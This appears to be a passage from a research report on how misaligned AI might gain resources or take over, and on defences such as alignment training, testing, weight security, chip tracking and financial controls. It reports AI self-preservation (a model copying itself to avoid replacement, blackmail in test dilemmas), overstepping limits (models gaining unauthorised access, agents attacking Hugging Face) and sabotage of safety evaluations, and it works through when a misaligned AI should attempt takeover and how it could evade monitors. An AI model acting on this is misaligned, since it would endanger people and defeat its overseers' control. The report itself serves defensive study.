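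The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 2,000 times less than Karnofsky's training figure. That much compute would run about 160,000 instances for a year, if each used as much as Karnofsky assumes. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, it would reach his training figure in just under five years. But Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-5 broke OpenAI's pattern of ever larger runs. *Counting AGIs* (2024) projects that a shortage of electric power will slow growth from 2030, and that the largest possible run will reach 10³⁰ FLOP in 2034.

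A developer's whole stock of chips is a better guide than a single training run. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated in October 2025 that the chips OpenAI used for running models could perform about 10²⁵ FLOP and generate about 19 trillion tokens a day. The number of digital workers this represents depends heavily on how it is converted.

| Assumption | Equivalent human workers |
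|---|---|
| A human brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP a second | About 100,000 |
| An instance needs 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, as Karnofsky assumed | About 1.2 million |
| A day's work takes as many tokens as GPT-5 uses on software tasks that take people eight hours | 2.4 million to 24 million |
| A day's work takes as many tokens as a person thinks in eight hours | About 80 million |

Epoch AI combined the two token methods and reached a central estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. These workers could do only tasks that AI could already do.

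The estimate assumed chips equivalent to 480,000 Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the total for five leading developers at about 6.1 million at the end of 2025, including chips used for research and training. If all those chips were switched to running models, as efficiently as OpenAI runs them, the same method would give about 90 million workers. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, these developers probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. Karnofsky's few hundred million is therefore plausible for all the world's chips together, which agrees with the upper part of Li and Bye's range. It is not yet plausible for one developer.

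Instances can also work faster than people. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its compute to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed. Together, they would do as much thinking as 50 million people. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects speeds of 10 to 100 times human level, but adds in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the physical world may respond too slowly for an AI to make full use of them.

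The estimate of how many AI copies could run is stronger than the argument that so many copies would win. China and India each have more than 800 million people of working age, and neither can dominate the world. The agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face cooperated, but they also duplicated work and quarrelled over tools. A misaligned AI would also have to control the copies, and METR's outside tester at Anthropic thought it could secretly use only about enough compute to run one.

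Karnofsky's best answer to this last point is that a misaligned AI may not need to take over the other instances if they already have similar goals. Instances of one model share the same weights, so a flaw from training could affect them all. He similarly argues that rival companies' AIs would not keep each other in check if they preferred to cooperate against humans.

Restricting AI to a small part of the world's compute would not necessarily be safer. Karnofsky uses Carl Shulman's phrase "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks" to describe a world with plenty of idle chips. A single escaped AI could rent them with little competition and build up its own population of instances. The AI would have to accumulate resources in that scenario, but would have much less need to in a world where people had already started the instances.

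### Weapons that need little material

Sotala argues that one sufficiently destructive skill, such as hacking, manipulation or biological warfare, could be enough to make an AI dangerous, even if it isn't better than people at everything. Such an AI might cause a catastrophe with far fewer resources than an army has.

In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) argue that AI is reducing the talent, materials and time needed to create serious threats. They estimate that half a dozen code-breaking experts might cost a million dollars per promising idea. AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars. At those prices, an AI's idea would be worth trying even if it were a million times less likely to work than an expert's.

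This saving is greatest when a computer can check the answer. A physical weapon has to work in the real world, so an AI would still need materials, somewhere to work and probably human helpers. Generous and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory wrote in November 2025 that AI did not yet appear to let individuals or small groups threaten a nation's survival. They warned that this might reflect the technology of the time rather than a lasting limit, and models have improved considerably since.

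An AI that wants to keep running also has a reason to avoid this route, because people operate the power stations and chip factories it depends on. If it killed most of these people, it would need enough robots and AI instances to take over their work. A commenter on *Counting AGIs* asks whether there would be enough AIs to sustain such a supply chain. This dependence would discourage an AI with long-term plans, but not one that cared only about the next few days.

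### Sabotage from a trusted position

An AI that already does critical work may need only the access that comes with the job to cause a catastrophe. Sotala gives the extreme example of a nuclear arsenal, where anyone with authority over the weapons could start a world war without superhuman intelligence.

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher writing in a personal capacity, describes less obvious cases in *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems* (2024). In one, a developer relies on a model to run its tests for misalignment, and the model corrupts the results so that its successors keep its goals. In another, a model that government employees use every day passes secrets to a rival country.

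Each model needs access, trust, an understanding of where it is working, and a plan that all its instances can follow without arousing suspicion, but neither needs money or extra compute. The plan could be difficult, because different instances might have to play different parts without being able to talk to each other. Hubinger proposes testing this with a war game in which a model writes a plan and separate copies have to carry it out. The game should be hard enough that most unprepared teams of people would fail, but the best-prepared ones would not.

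Hubinger doesn't expect a model of roughly human ability to take over the world itself. He thinks most of the direct danger will come from more intelligent systems, but that the critical mistake will probably happen earlier, around the time AIs start doing most alignment research in place of people. Sabotaging that research would delay accumulation, not make it unnecessary. The model responsible would gain nothing, but its successor would start with misaligned goals and everything the developer gave it.

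Sabotage may come sooner than a gradual accumulation of resources because developers and governments give the AI the access it needs. But the AI can damage only what its job gives it access to. A model that arranges one company's deliveries could do much less harm than one that tests the next generation of AI.

### Threats

AIs that can do harm could use threats to gain control over other people's resources. Karnofsky suggests that AIs could threaten political leaders or the heads of AI companies to make them cooperate. AIs with a secure base might also become capable of enough destruction to deter an attack on it, as many small countries do. Governments might see the AIs gathering resources there and still be unsure how dangerous the base was.

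To blackmail someone, the AI still needs a way to do the harm it threatens, or at least a victim who believes it has one. It also has to survive long enough to collect what it demands. The victim has to expect to be safer after giving in, which is hard to believe when the threat comes from an unknown program with no reputation to protect. Making a threat also reveals that the AI exists, so an AI that was growing undetected would have more to lose from blackmail than one that defenders had already found.

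Generous and colleagues argue that governments may not be able to threaten such an AI in return. Once it can copy itself and secure its own compute or energy, sanctions, legal penalties and even military force may lose their effect. But an AI that is trying to keep running and has only a few servers risks being shut down by an attack. It becomes hard to deter only after it has accumulated enough resources to survive one.

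### Would an AI act before it was ready?

An AI that could wait indefinitely would do best to act only when it was almost certain to succeed. *Can the AI afford to wait*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that waiting may be too risky, because further training could change the AI's goals or the developer could replace it with a better model. The post suggests that the "minimum viable takeover AI", the least capable AI that could take over, might still be worse than people at many mental tasks.

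Suppose an AI's chance of a successful takeover is 1% now and rises by one percentage point a month. If it is sure to stay in use with the same goals, it should wait more than eight years before trying. If it has a 10% chance of being replaced each month, it should act after eight or nine months, when its chance of success is 9% or 10%. If the monthly chance of replacement is 30%, it should act after two months, when its chance of success is only 3%. This assumes that being replaced is as bad for the AI's goals as trying and failing.

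Competition from other AIs adds to the pressure to act early. *Wouldn't weak AI agents provide warning* argues that a weak AI would expect more capable systems with different goals to appear soon, and might think even a small chance of success worth taking. Sotala imagines "wars of the desperate AIs", in which many such systems attack despite poor odds and do catastrophic damage before people contain them.

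LawAI, a group that studies AI and the law, describes a test in which a model read that its developer would replace it with one that had a different goal. The model then reasoned that it could avoid being replaced by copying itself to a new server. The testers had given it a goal and planted the message, so the test provides little evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

One reply to *Can the AI afford to wait* disputes that a takeover is the natural alternative to waiting. People with unusual goals rarely try to conquer the world, and an AI too weak to win could admit that its goals differ and negotiate. A small but reliable share of what it wanted could be worth more to it than a takeover attempt that would probably fail. Another reply suggests that an AI might not care much if training changed its goals.

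The commenters also disagree about how carefully such an AI would choose when to act. One expects any AI with more than about a 5% chance of success to behave rationally. Another thinks an AI could understand the world well and still reason badly about its own future goals. If so, some systems would act too early and others would wait too long.

Early attempts would be weaker and easier to notice than attempts by an AI that had prepared for years. They would give people evidence of the danger, but could still be disastrous. Sotala warns that an AI acting too soon might kill hundreds of millions of people, and that the resulting turmoil could make it harder to control the next AI. A lack of attempts would be poor evidence of safety. Karnofsky compares AIs to a population that doesn't revolt until it sees a real chance of winning.

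### Are resources the route to catastrophe?

To gain lasting control of the world, an AI would almost certainly have to accumulate resources or be given them. It would need to power its chips and replace them when they fail, resist every attempt to remove it, and stay ahead of rival AIs. No AI system has gained anything close to what this would take.

Mass harm does not always require accumulating resources. An AI system with authority over something dangerous might already have all the access it needs, and one with a rare destructive skill might need only a little money and a few helpers. The amount needed also falls as AI becomes more capable, so resources that are harmless under a system's control today might be dangerous after an upgrade.

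Small gains in resources could still make these shortcuts much more dangerous. An AI with no hidden copy gets only one attempt, because people can switch it off if it fails, but a copy on a single server they don't know about lets it try again. That first server could therefore increase the danger more than another thousand would once the AI's holdings were secure.

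## How far can the creation of misaligned systems be prevented?

A misaligned AI with even one hidden server is hard to remove, so the surest protection is to keep such systems from existing or from leaving their developer's control. Developers can train models to have the intended goals, test them before use, and guard their weights. Governments could also ban building the most capable systems.

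### Training systems to have the intended goals

Developers train a language model in stages. In *pretraining*, it learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, and in doing so learns a lot about how people and fictional AIs behave. Later stages use worked examples and reinforcement learning to make it useful. *Alignment training* is the part meant to give it acceptable goals and conduct. No developer can cover every situation a model will meet, so what the model learns from this training has to *generalise*, or carry over to situations unlike those in training.

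*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of alignment training on older Anthropic models by measuring how often a model misbehaved in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI agent learns that the engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In the others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. These are the average results for Claude Sonnet 4.

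| Added training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of explained examples | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

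Showing the model the right action helped only a little, but showing it the reasons for that action helped a lot. The advice worked best for its size, 3 million tokens, or about as much text as 25 novels. It also differed most from the tests, because in the advice a person faced the dilemma and the AI only had to discuss it. The quality of the answers was crucial. Claude had revised each one to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that revision, misbehaviour was 19%.

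The advice training also improved the model's behaviour in a broader automated audit. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not, even when it nearly eliminated misbehaviour on the test. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such dilemmas, and it almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations very different from those in its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. Such narrow training can leave a developer worse informed than before, because it removes the misbehaviour the test would detect without fixing most of the underlying problem.

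Kutasov and colleagues think the original misbehaviour came from a gap in training. Almost all of Sonnet 4's alignment training consisted of conversations, so when it had to act as an agent, it drew on descriptions of AIs in its training data, including science fiction. It misbehaved more when the AI in the dilemma had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

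However, that later training was itself meant to make the model harmless. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit a badly designed score. The distributor's purchasing agent learned to take spare machines this way, and none of the three dilemmas tests for it.

The same examples can also teach models different lessons. Before the main alignment training in *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), models read documents about how they were supposed to behave. Models that had read different documents could come out of identical alignment training with different values. This gives developers another way to influence a model, but they cannot tell what it has learned by looking only at the examples.

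Anthropic has used the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Opus 4.5, but in July 2026 it reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these, and the UK AI Security Institute's incident with the public software project, partly to poor operational security. It also names two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The testers had removed the models' safeguards against hacking, so the incidents do not show how often this would happen in ordinary use. But a model with well-generalised values should have stopped when it noticed that the systems were real.

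In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The results from May showed that carefully chosen training can carry over from one kind of situation to another, but developers cannot yet count on it.

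AI may speed up the search for better methods. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes how Claude searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on other models. Claude found fixes for all ten kinds of failure it worked on, such as violating people's privacy, without making the models less capable. But the study measured success on public benchmarks, and Kutasov and colleagues' experience with Sonnet 4.5 shows that a better score can be misleading. A developer that relied on a misaligned model for this work would also risk the sabotage that Evan Hubinger describes.

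In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (posting as evhub, 2025) considered most current models fairly well aligned but was still very worried about future ones. The main difficulty is that developers have no reliable way to tell whether alignment training has worked. Cost is a smaller obstacle, since a few million tokens of text are a trivial expense for a company that trains leading models.

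### Testing models and withholding those that fail

A developer that cannot guarantee a model's goals can test the model and refuse to use it if the results are bad, but rare misbehaviour is easy to miss. Suppose a model misbehaves in one task out of 10,000. A developer that runs 1,000 test tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers then give the model a million tasks a day, it will misbehave about 100 times a day.

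Tests can mislead in other ways too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists several limitations of the company's assessment: models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, some misalignment may appear only in contexts that testers did not try, and a model's abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as developers scale it up.

In its risk report, Anthropic argues that its models probably could not do much harm without anyone noticing, that the misalignment it knows about is unlikely to do much damage, and that severe misalignment the company has missed is very unlikely. Anthropic thought its safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if it had missed a severe misalignment that affected everything a model did. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the report, the company raised its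 overall rating for this kind of risk from "very low" to "low".

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models in July was probably low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

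The reason for the agreement matters more than the agreement itself, because limited ability makes a misaligned model safe only until a more capable one replaces it, whereas a good safeguard might protect against both models. METR's finding therefore gives little reassurance about models released since July.

The review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication. It made no redactions, and its feedback did not change their conclusions. METR had reviewed an earlier Anthropic report in October 2025, when the company rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 as very low but not negligible (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). Since then, outside review has become more regular, and Anthropic's own estimate of the risk has risen.

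Developers can also overlook failures in their own safeguards. According to the blogger's summary, Anthropic found an eleven-month gap in the *classifiers*, or automatic filters, that help stop people from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. That gap concerned misuse, but a filter for misaligned behaviour could also fail unnoticed.

Testing may get harder as models improve. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and testers read it for signs of bad intentions. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's interpretability researchers are trying to examine a model's internal calculations directly, which would help even if the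 model wrote nothing down.

A test protects people only if the developer acts on the result in time. Companies often use a new model for their own work before they release it. If the model is misaligned, it may have access to the company's code and chips while testers are still deciding whether to release it. Developers therefore need to test models before using them internally as well as before releasing them.

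Withholding a model costs its developer revenue and may let competitors get ahead. Anthropic once committed to slowing down or stopping if it could not show that the risks were acceptable. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, has criticised the company for abandoning these commitments in the third version of its safety policy. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility and cited the delay of the company's Mythos model as one of several costly steps it had taken for safety. The delay shows that a company can hold back a model without a fixed commitment to do so. But without such a commitment, it is harder for outsiders to predict what the company will do next time, with more money at stake.

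### Replication thresholds and state laws

Companies try to settle some of these decisions in advance with a *safety framework*, a document that lists abilities a model might develop and how the company will respond. The early frameworks included a model's ability to copy itself. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 treated signs of autonomous replication as a reason for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, covered replication under "model autonomy". Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 had a threshold for models that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of themselves on rented hardware.

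All three companies later gave replication less weight. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its threshold with a checkpoint that calls for further testing but doesn't automatically require stronger safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI moved replication to a group of research categories, which carry weaker obligations than the risks it formally tracks. Google DeepMind appears to have dropped its threshold in February 2025 and focused on AI research ability and deceptive reasoning instead. Companies revise these documents often, so the current versions may differ.

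There is a reasonable argument for the change. An AI that can do its developer's research might be dangerous well before it can support itself on rented servers, because it already has compute and access. A low threshold for replication could also impose expensive safeguards on a model that would be more of a nuisance than a threat. But Palisade Research's tests showed that Claude models became much better at installing working copies on new servers soon after the change.

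The thresholds that remain can be hard to apply. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated AI research. But METR, which had access to extensive non-public data, also found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The blogger's summary adds that Anthropic's models had reached the top of the scale on its best task-based tests of research ability. Those tests can no longer show how far past the threshold a model might be.

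Three American states have turned some of these voluntary practices into legal duties. According to The Paypers, a news site for the payments industry, in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the main requirements are these:

| State | In force | What large developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days |
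| New York (RAISE Act) | From 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois (SB 315) | From the start of 2027 | Meet duties similar to those in the other two states |

The New York law applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

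These laws mostly require developers to disclose what they are doing, and let them decide how much risk to accept. Disclosure can expose a broken promise and help other companies learn from an incident, but it will rarely stop an incident that is under way. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did most of their work in less than a week, well within California's 15-day reporting deadline. The penalties are also small for companies of this size. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, and Anthropic spent that much on computing about every 15 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

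Federal law could override much of this. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic shared a draft bill with Congress that would have replaced significant parts of state law with federal rules. Calvin objected that the bill set a very high bar for the government to block a dangerous model. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the draft better.

### Securing the weights

Good training and testing achieve little if someone steals the model's weights and retrains them for other goals. The thief can also run the model without the developer's monitoring. A misaligned model might itself try to steal its weights.

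A developer can make a model's weights harder to steal by letting few people and programs reach them, requiring two employees to approve any copy, and keeping them encrypted except while the chips are using them. It can also limit how fast data leaves the servers. If the weights take up a terabyte (1,000 gigabytes), a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second could send them out in about 13 minutes. With a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, sending them would take 100 days, which would give the staff much longer to notice.

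Such a limit works better for a research server than for a large commercial service. OpenAI's chips could generate an estimated 19 trillion tokens a day in 2025. At roughly four bytes a token, that is 76 terabytes of text, or 76 times the size of the weights in the example. A developer with this much legitimate traffic would have to set separate limits for each group of machines and look for unusual patterns.

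Strict security slows the company's own researchers, who need to run and modify models every day. It also depends on staff following the rules. In one of the 2026 incidents at Anthropic, a wrongly configured test environment gave models access to the internet. OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to some of its own systems. As far as the companies have reported, neither incident involved stolen weights, but both show that leading developers can lose control of access they thought they had restricted.

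Guarding a model's weights helps keep any hidden deployment on machines the company can shut down, but it does nothing about a misaligned model that stays where it is.

### Why published weights cannot be recalled

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it permanently gives up this protection. Every download is a full copy that runs without contacting the developer, so the developer cannot shut it down. Removing the file from a website stops new downloads from that site but does not affect existing copies, and anyone who has one can publish it again.

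A developer can fix a hosted model for every customer at once. If it finds a fault in an open-weight model, it can only release a better version and hope that people use it. A licence might forbid dangerous uses, but a court can enforce it only against someone it can identify, so it offers little protection against a program running on an unknown server. Anyone with a copy of the model can also retrain it, which may undo any alignment training.

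A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights has to consider what the model might become after other people modify it, as well as test the version it plans to release. One cautious approach is to offer the model as a hosted service first and publish the weights months later if nothing has gone wrong. This gives the developer a chance to withdraw the model before the weights are public, after which withdrawal no longer works.

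Open weights have benefits, including for safety. Palisade Research used open-weight models to study self-replication, and people can run such models without sending private data to a company. A ban on open weights would remove these benefits even for the many models that are too weak to be dangerous. The case for withholding weights is strongest for models that could earn money, spread or help make weapons without human assistance.

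One developer's caution also helps only for a limited time if others publish their models. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are six to seven months behind in hacking ability. If that gap holds, a skill that a company guards today will be available to anyone with enough chips in about seven months. Defenders could still try to control the chips that such models need, but that defence applies after a misaligned system has been created, when it is accumulating resources.

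### Not building the most capable systems

Training, testing and security cannot rule out a dangerous model. The most drastic alternative is to stop building more capable models until researchers know how to make them safe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out how this could work in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They define artificial superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects such an AI to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like present methods.

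The United States and China would lead the agreement, because most advanced AI development takes place there. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries paused, a developer elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years, so the agreement would have to cover nearly the whole world.

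One proposal would limit the total number of operations used to train a new model. Anyone could train a model with less than 10²² FLOP. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and larger ones would be illegal. The upper limit is low by present standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much computation, and Grok 4 took about 500 times as much. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

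To verify this, governments would locate the world's AI chips and move them into monitored facilities, where inspectors would check whether they were running old models or training new ones. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000, outside these facilities. The limit is so low because, by a rough calculation, 16 chips that each perform 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP, but about four years to reach 10²⁴.

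The agreement would also ban some research, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge is "normally a bad idea". They argue that a limit on computing would not last without the ban. Better methods have cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. At that pace, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, so anyone could train it without approval. A single breakthrough could shorten that time. The *transformer*, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

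Inspectors cannot search for research ideas as they would for a warehouse full of chips. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, and they think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. That seems optimistic if AI systems can do more and more of the research themselves. A government would then have to monitor both the researchers and the work that existing models were doing.

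**Enforcement** is the most obvious weakness. Verification can reveal a secret project, but it cannot stop a country from openly breaking the agreement. The other members would begin with diplomacy, sanctions and export controls, and could then disrupt the project by other means. Since the chips would still exist, a country that seized its monitored facilities might make substantial progress before anyone intervened. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would delay it by perhaps a decade or more, but would also end the use of AI that the agreement is meant to preserve. Scher and colleagues chose the more permissive version, which keeps the chips, as a compromise. They concede that members might have to choose between tolerating a covert project and abandoning the agreement to build superintelligence themselves.

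**Lost benefits** would grow with the length of the halt, which could last for decades. The world would miss whatever more capable general models might have contributed to medicine, science and the economy, and investors in AI would lose a great deal of money. Scher and colleagues accept these losses because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable. Someone who thinks the chance is far lower, or expects alignment training to keep up with capability, could reasonably oppose a halt. A halt would also prevent researchers from trying their methods on more capable models, and Kutasov and colleagues say they do not know how well their own methods will work on such models.

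Tracking chips and researchers could give governments new means of repression. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, because a handful of people might end up controlling a superintelligence. They propose narrow powers, openness and shared control between countries as safeguards. These safeguards would probably work better in a democracy than in a state that already keeps close watch on its scientists.

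No government has agreed to anything like this, and Scher and colleagues do not expect one to soon. They suggest starting with smaller steps that countries could extend later, such as sharing information and building trust. But delay makes their plan harder to carry out, because they designed it to take effect before AI could substantially automate its own development. After that point, limits on training would not be enough, and governments would also have to control how people run existing models. METR thinks Anthropic's models may have crossed an early warning threshold for automating AI development by July 2026, only eight months after the proposal appeared.

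## How could accumulation be stopped?

Some misaligned systems may get past training, testing and security, so defenders also need ways to contain them. Such a system depends on other people for most of what it needs. Cloud companies rent it computers, sellers accept its money and websites let it open accounts, and any of them can refuse. Many of the checks they could use already exist, but governments and companies designed them for human criminals, spies and smugglers.

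### Checking who rents computers

American cloud companies, unlike banks, generally don't have to establish who their customers are. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, proposed a rule to change that. *Know Your Cloud Customer* (Egan, Simon and colleagues, 2024) explains that the rule would have required cloud companies to identify, assess and track their foreign customers. BIS could also have barred or restricted business with people or countries that it linked to hacking through American clouds. Companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that might help with cyberattacks (Mondaq, 2024).

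Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* traces the proposal to two presidential orders, one from 2021 on hacking and a later one on AI. The Commerce Department had not issued a final rule when President Biden left office in January 2025, and President Trump revoked the AI order that day.

The department's November 2026 rule on remote computing is much narrower. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre will provide a large amount of computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips, and linked data centres count as one. BIS (2026) presents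 the rule as a way to stop customers from remotely using chips that they may not import.

This rule would rarely apply to a misaligned AI, which has no headquarters and could do a lot with fewer chips than the threshold. Suppose a very large model's weights take up 5 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy would need about 64 chips, less than a tenth of the threshold.

A general duty to identify customers would work best against an AI that has to open its own account. Every model AISI tested in 2025 failed a simulated identity check, though newer ones may do better. The duty would do little to stop an agent that already works for a legitimate customer. The hospital distributor's purchasing agent would have passed an identity check, since the distributor is a real company that pays its bills. To catch the agent, the cloud company would have had to notice that the new server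 orders were unusual and ask a named employee about them.

### Tracking chips

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare AI chips to uranium, which governments control to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. They want governments to monitor chip shipments, keep inventories and confirm that owners have retired old chips. They also want chips to have location checks in their *firmware*, or built-in software.

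One kind of location check relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a question that only that chip can answer and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Checks from several servers narrow down the area. This can reveal that a chip has left the country where it should be, but not what it is being used for or by whom, so it would not detect a misaligned AI that rented chips in an ordinary data centre.

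Hendrycks and colleagues treat the location feature as a well-defined technical problem and the enforcement of export controls as an open-ended one. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The November 2026 rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. People presumably use most smuggled chips for ordinary work, but an owner who is hiding chips from the authorities is unlikely to report a strange customer to them.

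Finding out what a chip is doing is harder than finding out where it is. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) notes that even the H100 keeps no tamper-proof record of its use. Whoever controls the machine can reset or forge the chip's activity counters. The paper proposes sending the chip puzzles and timing its answers, because a chip busy with other work should answer late.

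Different puzzles test different parts of the chip. Some require many calculations at once, while others require a long chain of them in a fixed order. A third kind requires multiplying large grids of numbers, which accounts for more than 90% of the arithmetic in a language model. A separate test checks whether data is in the chip's own fast memory or somewhere slower.

The inspector chooses a minimum rate λ, in puzzles per second, and averages the solving time over many rounds. The chip passes if

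average time ≤ 1/λ

The average matters because the chip solves the first kind of puzzle by trying inputs until one works, so single times vary by luck. If an idle chip takes 2 seconds on average, about one answer in seven will take more than 4 seconds by chance. But the average of 100 answers will almost always be between 1.4 and 2.6 seconds, so an average of 3 seconds would be strong evidence that something else is using the chip.

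Monfared and colleagues describe these measurements as indicators, not proof, and the puzzles can use considerable power. The inspector does not need to see the customer's model or data, which helps protect privacy. However, somebody must first connect the chip to the inspector, so the method suits a licensed data centre better than a search for hidden machines.

### Blocking money

If an agent uses a bank account or a card, the company that provides it can close it. Companies can also freeze some cryptocurrencies. A *stablecoin* is a cryptocurrency designed to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar, and is normally issued by a company. Tether and Circle, which issue the two largest, can freeze their coins at any address. In November 2023, Tether froze about $225 million during an American investigation of a human-trafficking and fraud ring in Southeast Asia. The GENIUS Act, a US law signed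 in July 2025, requires issuers to be able to carry out lawful orders to freeze coins.

A freeze has to come before the owner moves the money, and Bitcoin has no issuer that could freeze it. Qu and colleagues note that nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet itself. They still want courts to be able to freeze or seize an agent's funds where possible, and to hold liable the people who helped launch the agent or profited from it.

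Even if nobody can freeze a misaligned AI's cryptocurrency wallet, the AI still needs someone to accept its money. Most cryptocurrencies record every payment on a public ledger, so once investigators have linked one address to the AI, exchanges and cloud companies can refuse money that came from it. This fails if the AI uses a currency that hides where payments came from or finds a seller who does not check.

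Qu and colleagues also suggest imposing some extra cost or inconvenience on fully automated customers. For example, a cloud company could ask for a refundable deposit of $500 on each new account. A small business with one account would hardly notice, but an AI that wanted 1,000 accounts would have to tie up $500,000. By raising the cost of each new instance, the deposit would give defenders more time to remove existing ones.

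### Is crime or compute easier to block?

Suppose a misaligned AI gets money through fraud and spends it on rented chips. AI safety researchers disagree about whether defenders could more easily block the fraud or the rental.

Some think it would be hard to stop an AI from committing fraud but fairly easy to stop it from buying compute. Fraud has a huge number of possible victims, and police already struggle with human offenders. But a capable model needs specialised chips, and an AI that runs more copies has to rent more machines, which makes it easier to find.

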